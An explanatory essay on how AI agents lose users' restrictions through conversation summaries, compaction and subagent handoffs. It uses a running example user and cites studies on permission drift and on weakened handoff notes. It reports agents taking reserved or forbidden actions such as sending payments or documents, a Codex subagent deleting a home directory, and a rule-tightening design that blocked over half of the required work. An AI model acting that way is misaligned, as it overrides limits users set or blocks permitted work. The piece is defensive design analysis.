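Part of a permission can work like a restriction, as "up to $200 each" does in Monday's message. If the agent forgets the whole message, it stops paying. But if it forgets only the limit and remembers that it renews her subscriptions, it will act as if she gave it a wider permission, and it might pay $2,000 for the design tool. A summary that keeps goals and drops conditions is likely to cause this mistake.

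Forgetting a restriction is more dangerous than forgetting a permission, which is a reason to keep restrictions in force until the user lifts them but let permissions lapse. Claude Code already treats statements in conversation roughly this way. Developers can also use this rule to decide what a summary should keep when there isn't room for everything.

A restriction can outlive its purpose, however, and then block work that the user needs. Suppose Dana tells the agent in March not to touch her accounting software until the audit is over. In June, the auditors' final letter arrives in an inbox that the agent can read. In Claude Code, the agent would still have to wait for Dana to lift the restriction. Waiting is sensible here, because the letter might be forged or cover only one of two audits. Dana can lift the restriction with one message, but if she is unavailable, the software's renewal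 might fall due and she could lose it.

If she had said "until July 1", she would have set the end of the restriction herself, and a harness with a clock could lift it on that date without anyone having to judge whether it still applied. Anthropic's documentation makes no exception for dates, but one would be reasonable.

The proposal has a further problem when a restriction and a permission depend on each other. Suppose Dana has given the agent permission to pay for her plans, and tells it, "Don't cancel the old plan until I've tested the new one." She tests it, is satisfied and never mentions it again. If both instructions stay in force, the agent pays for two plans every month. If the permission lapses while the restriction stays, the supplier cancels the old plan for non-payment. Had Dana not finished testing, this is what the restriction was meant to prevent. Neither result is safe by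 default, so the agent has to ask about both instructions together before the permission runs out.

Old restrictions also accumulate. An agent that has collected thirty in a year will keep stopping to ask questions, and Dana may turn the questions off, as many Claude Code users do. It would be better for the agent to ask occasionally whether she still wants an old restriction. If she doesn't reply, the restriction should stay in force, but a permission she doesn't renew should end. The proposal is therefore a good rule for interpreting silence, as long as the agent still asks.

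### What a subagent receives

An agent often divides a job among other agents, called subagents. Each subagent starts from a task description the agent writes, so a restriction left out of that description is lost, even if the session is far from full. If Dana's agent tells a subagent to "get a refund from the design tool's supplier", the subagent may write to the supplier at once.

The subagent also can't easily tell whose request it is. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so every task looks fully authorised. OpenAI's rule that messages from other agents have no authority by default wouldn't help here, because the request arrives in the user's place. An outside service may also be unable to identify whose request it is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes subagents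 whose credentials identify the running program but not the user, so their actions are authenticated but can't be traced to what the user originally authorised.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads agents to take actions the user had reserved. In one of its 600 office tasks, a user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but says that nothing may go out before approval. The agents have the tool that sends the payments. Nobody tries to deceive them. The results below are averages over five models.

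| How the agents worked | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Equals passing work to each other | 86% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 94% | 2.7% |
| Two levels of supervisors | 98% | 11.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors | 99% | 19.8% |

More than seven in ten losses of the restriction happened at the first handoff, however many levels there were. Extra levels made it more likely that some agent would act without the restriction, but they didn't make the agents lose it more often.

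A careful model at the end of the chain can hide the fact that a restriction was lost earlier. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the restriction in about 45 percent of runs, far more often than teams of any other model, but under supervisors they took a reserved action in only 1 percent of tasks. When Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 25 percent. If Dana's agent runs on a strong model and delegates payments to a cheap one, a test of the strong model alone is weak evidence of whether the team will respect her limits.

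Xu and colleagues cite a real case from July 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex was supposed to clean up one project folder, but a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. This case is weak evidence that an agent lost track of a restriction. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that such deletions most commonly happened when the agent had full access to the computer, tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the home directory by mistake.

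A handoff note can also mention a restriction but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. Agents working from 64 notes, most of them weakened in this way, chose a forbidden action 85 percent of the time. The agents never did so after the researchers restored the full record. They were told to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them, which must have raised the 85 percent figure.

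In a related test, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 81 percent to zero when the note marked the action as blocked, but only to 73 percent when the note gave just the unmet condition. Dana's agent should therefore write "do not send anything until Dana has seen it" in its handoffs rather than "Dana's review is pending".

### Where to keep a restriction

The easiest remedy is to word the restriction more firmly. When Wang and colleagues added "This is an important constraint", the share of restrictions kept rose from 9 to 22 percent for one summariser and from 24 to 38 percent for another, so both still lost most of them.

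A saved instruction file works better because it doesn't depend on the conversation. In Claude Code, both the model and the classifier that reviews its actions read this file. In Chen's results, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a user instruction. Putting the rules back after every compaction also kept violations at zero and took about 47 tokens of text. However, somebody has to put the restriction in the file, and Dana only said hers aloud. Gamage's results show that a model can also disobey a rule it can still read.

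Software can record Dana's instructions for her. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list the lasting restrictions and preferences, and attach the list to each summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of them, and the agent's answers to test questions complied 93 to 96 percent of the time. The method as described only adds to the list, so a restriction might stay on it after Dana has lifted it. Saving the full conversation to a file is less promising, because an agent that has forgotten a restriction has no particular reason to look for it.

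The deny rule that Anthropic recommends for a hard guarantee applies in every permission mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. But it matches commands as written, so it can't depend on whether Dana has seen an email, and a different command with the same effect might get past it. Dana could use the rule to block the sending tool altogether and send the agent's drafts herself. That would enforce her restriction exactly but give her more work.

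Handoffs need a check that doesn't rely on the agents passing the restriction along. Claude Code's classifier reviews a task before a subagent starts it, while the classifier can still distinguish the main agent's ideas from the user's requests. But if compaction has already removed Dana's restriction from the conversation, the classifier can miss it too.

Xu and colleagues tested two other designs. In the first, a separate agent turned the user's original request into a rule for each tool, kept the rules outside the team and checked every action against them. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six configurations and blocked at most 3.5 percent of the actions that the tasks required. In the second, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them. This prevented every unauthorised action but blocked up to 54.5 percent of the required ones, because the agents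 couldn't foresee what later steps would need and tightened the rules too far. The first design is better for Dana, but it relies on a single request made at the start, so someone would have to update the rules whenever she changed her mind.

A record of who said what, and when, would make that possible. Ding and colleagues say an always-on agent should track the source and time of each stored item, and observe that agents rarely re-examine an old item's authority. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that memory systems kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations tested, and that labelling each stored memory with its authority ended the resulting unauthorised actions.

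For Dana's restriction, the record would hold her exact words, the date, confirmation that she said them herself, and any later message that changed them. A subagent could then check a request against her words instead of the main agent's paraphrase. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such a check before every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay, and warns against treating another agent's output as proof of authorisation. The date would also help with outdated restrictions, because an agent that finds a three-month-old "until the audit is over" can quote it to Dana and ask whether it still applies.
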